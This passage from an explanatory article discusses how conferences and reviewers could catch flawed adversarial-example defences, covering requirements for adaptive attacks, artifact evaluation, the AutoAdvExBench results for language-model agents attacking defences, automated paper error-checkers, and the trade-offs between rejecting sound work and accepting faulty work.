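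Citing AutoAttack is a newer way to answer the checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) quotes the guide's advice on adaptive attacks, diverse attacks and convergence, and responds by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images. This is reasonable because the paper doesn't propose a defence against adversarial examples. A paper that does propose one would still need to run an adaptive attack.

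Reviewers can ask for numbers, which are harder to give as a formality. Authors can simply say yes to "Did you perform adaptive attacks?", but they need to run an experiment to answer "What is the model's accuracy under your adaptive attack when you remove the defence?", and a reviewer can tell whether the answer makes sense.

### What conferences can do

A conference could write these requirements into its call for papers, but a rule that only asks for an adaptive attack would catch little, because most of the papers that Tramèr and colleagues refuted already had one. Guidance alone hasn't been enough either. Carlini notes that he and others wrote a paper mainly to help reviewers recognise a good evaluation, yet IEEE S&P still accepted papers with impossible results two years in a row.

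Requiring a full curve of accuracy against perturbation budget would be better, but somebody has to check it. AI-Guardian and Sabre both published damning curves, and nobody objected. A conference could ask authors to enter a few values in the submission form, such as accuracy at ε = 0.5 on MNIST, and automatically return any paper whose values exceed the limit. This would catch only the crudest errors, but it would take no reviewer time.

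In artifact evaluation, a committee checks that a paper's code works, but it can confirm a wrong result because faulty code, like DEEPSEC's FGSM, can run without trouble. The committee would also have to run a test that faulty code could fail, such as the authors' attack on the undefended network. Artifact evaluation usually happens after acceptance, so the committee would have to run this test earlier for the result to affect the decision.

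Corrections after publication depend heavily on the original authors' cooperation, as Carlini found when he tried to get Sabre's missing code. Before publishing a paper, a conference could require its authors to archive the exact code and model that produced the results. Authors could still publish repairs, but critics would have a stable version to test. A track for refutations, which a 2025 position paper proposed, would give critics a reason to test it.

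### Can software attack every submission?

AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark on which language-model agents broke few defences in their original code, contains 51 implementations from 46 research papers, plus the 24 simplified implementations. Besides the paper and code, an agent gets a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter within that budget. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as attacked if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

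Models given only the paper and code and asked to write an attack broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts. The team then built an agent that works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got the classifier running for 31 of the 51 research implementations, made it differentiable for 22, completed one step of FGSM for 13, and extended that to PGD for 11. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. Reading the defence's paper didn't help the agents and sometimes made them worse.

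The targets included three versions of Sabre. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the first version's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% and the third's from 87.9% to 18.6%. None of the agents made real progress against the second. Carlini's attacks on Sabre were already public, so the models may have seen them in training, although the team found that giving an agent an existing attack paper didn't significantly improve its results.

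Carlini and colleagues report better results in the version of the benchmark published at ICML in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while several agents combined broke 37% and 87%. The project's public log of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these figures covers a model from 2026, and current models are much better programmers.

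Even a perfect attacker couldn't score 100%, because some of the defences are partly sound. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy", one of the targets, has a clean accuracy of 85.4% and would count as attacked only if its accuracy under attack fell below 42.7%. RobustBench lists the published model at 53.08% after years of testing.

A conference could afford to run the agents on every defence submitted with code, since they cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first experiments. A script can verify an agent's success by checking the altered images. Using the authors' own code and trained model would largely avoid the doubts about settings that Carlini and colleagues raised about their own successes. An agent's failure would be almost no evidence that a defence is robust as long as agents still fail to break most of the defences they attack.

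### Can software find errors in the text?

Other systems read a paper and list its mistakes without running any code. *To Err Is Human* (2025) built a checker of this kind and ran it on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%.

That error rate is low enough for the flags to be useful if somebody checks each one, but too high for automatic rejection. If a checker raised five flags on a paper, and each had an independent 83.2% chance of being right, there would be a 60% chance that at least one was wrong. A correct flag can also concern a minor problem that doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

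Less careful set-ups do much worse. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three freely available models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether they had "clear errors". The models answered yes for most articles. Gemma 3 27B did so for almost all of them, and another model did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Some of those articles surely contain errors, but reviewers can't identify them from answers that hardly vary.

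Language models' detection rates look encouraging on errors that people have already confirmed. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in their equations or proofs, and concludes that a single call to a language model would have caught more than half. Those errors are all visible in the papers, but defences often fail because of problems that aren't. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) built its test set from withdrawn preprints and removed those whose problem a reader couldn't find in the manuscript, including bugs in code. That rule would have excluded the fault in Sabre's gradient.

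Another way to test a checker is to plant errors in sound papers, but these can be too easy to find. *FLAWS* (2025) used two language models to insert errors, then discarded those that a model could find. Only 39% of one model's errors and 7% of the other's remained.

A language model is probably most useful for checking defence papers when a reviewer gives it the specific comparisons to make, as Carlini did when he had GPT-4 read the Sabre paper. A person can confirm in seconds whether one table entry is larger than another, so a false alarm wastes little time.

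### Rejecting sound work and accepting faulty work

A stricter reviewer will also reject some good papers. In the invented example from the section on prediction, 900 of 1,000 defences fail, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the papers whose defence fails and 30% of the others. The table compares three policies with these figures, assuming that a requested adaptive attack exposes 80% of the faulty defences it is run on and never breaks a sound one.

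| Policy | Faulty papers accepted | Sound papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every paper with the sign | 180 | 70 |
| Request an attack from papers with the sign | 324 | 100 |
| Request an attack from every paper | 180 | 100 |

Rejecting every paper that shows the warning sign removes as many faulty papers as testing every paper, but it also rejects 30 of the 100 sound ones. Testing only the papers that show the sign takes 250 fewer attacks than testing every paper, but it accepts 144 more faulty defences. In every case, most of the accepted defences are still faulty because so few of those submitted were sound.

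Rejecting a sound paper often delays it by some months, since the authors can revise it and submit it elsewhere. Accepting a faulty paper can mislead people who deploy the defence, and other researchers may spend weeks refuting it or comparing their own work with its inflated score. This difference favours strict reviewing, but sound defences are rare, so each one lost matters more, and a student whose good paper is rejected several times may give up on it.

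Reviewers can often avoid both mistakes by asking for a smaller claim. If a paper claims 68% robust accuracy in its abstract, but a black-box attack in its own table lowers that to 47%, the authors can put 47% in the abstract and explain why PGD was a weaker attack. The method may still be worth publishing at that number, provided reviewers don't reject it for not beating the best published result. Rejection makes sense when the authors can't explain an impossible or contradictory result, or won't try to attack their own design.
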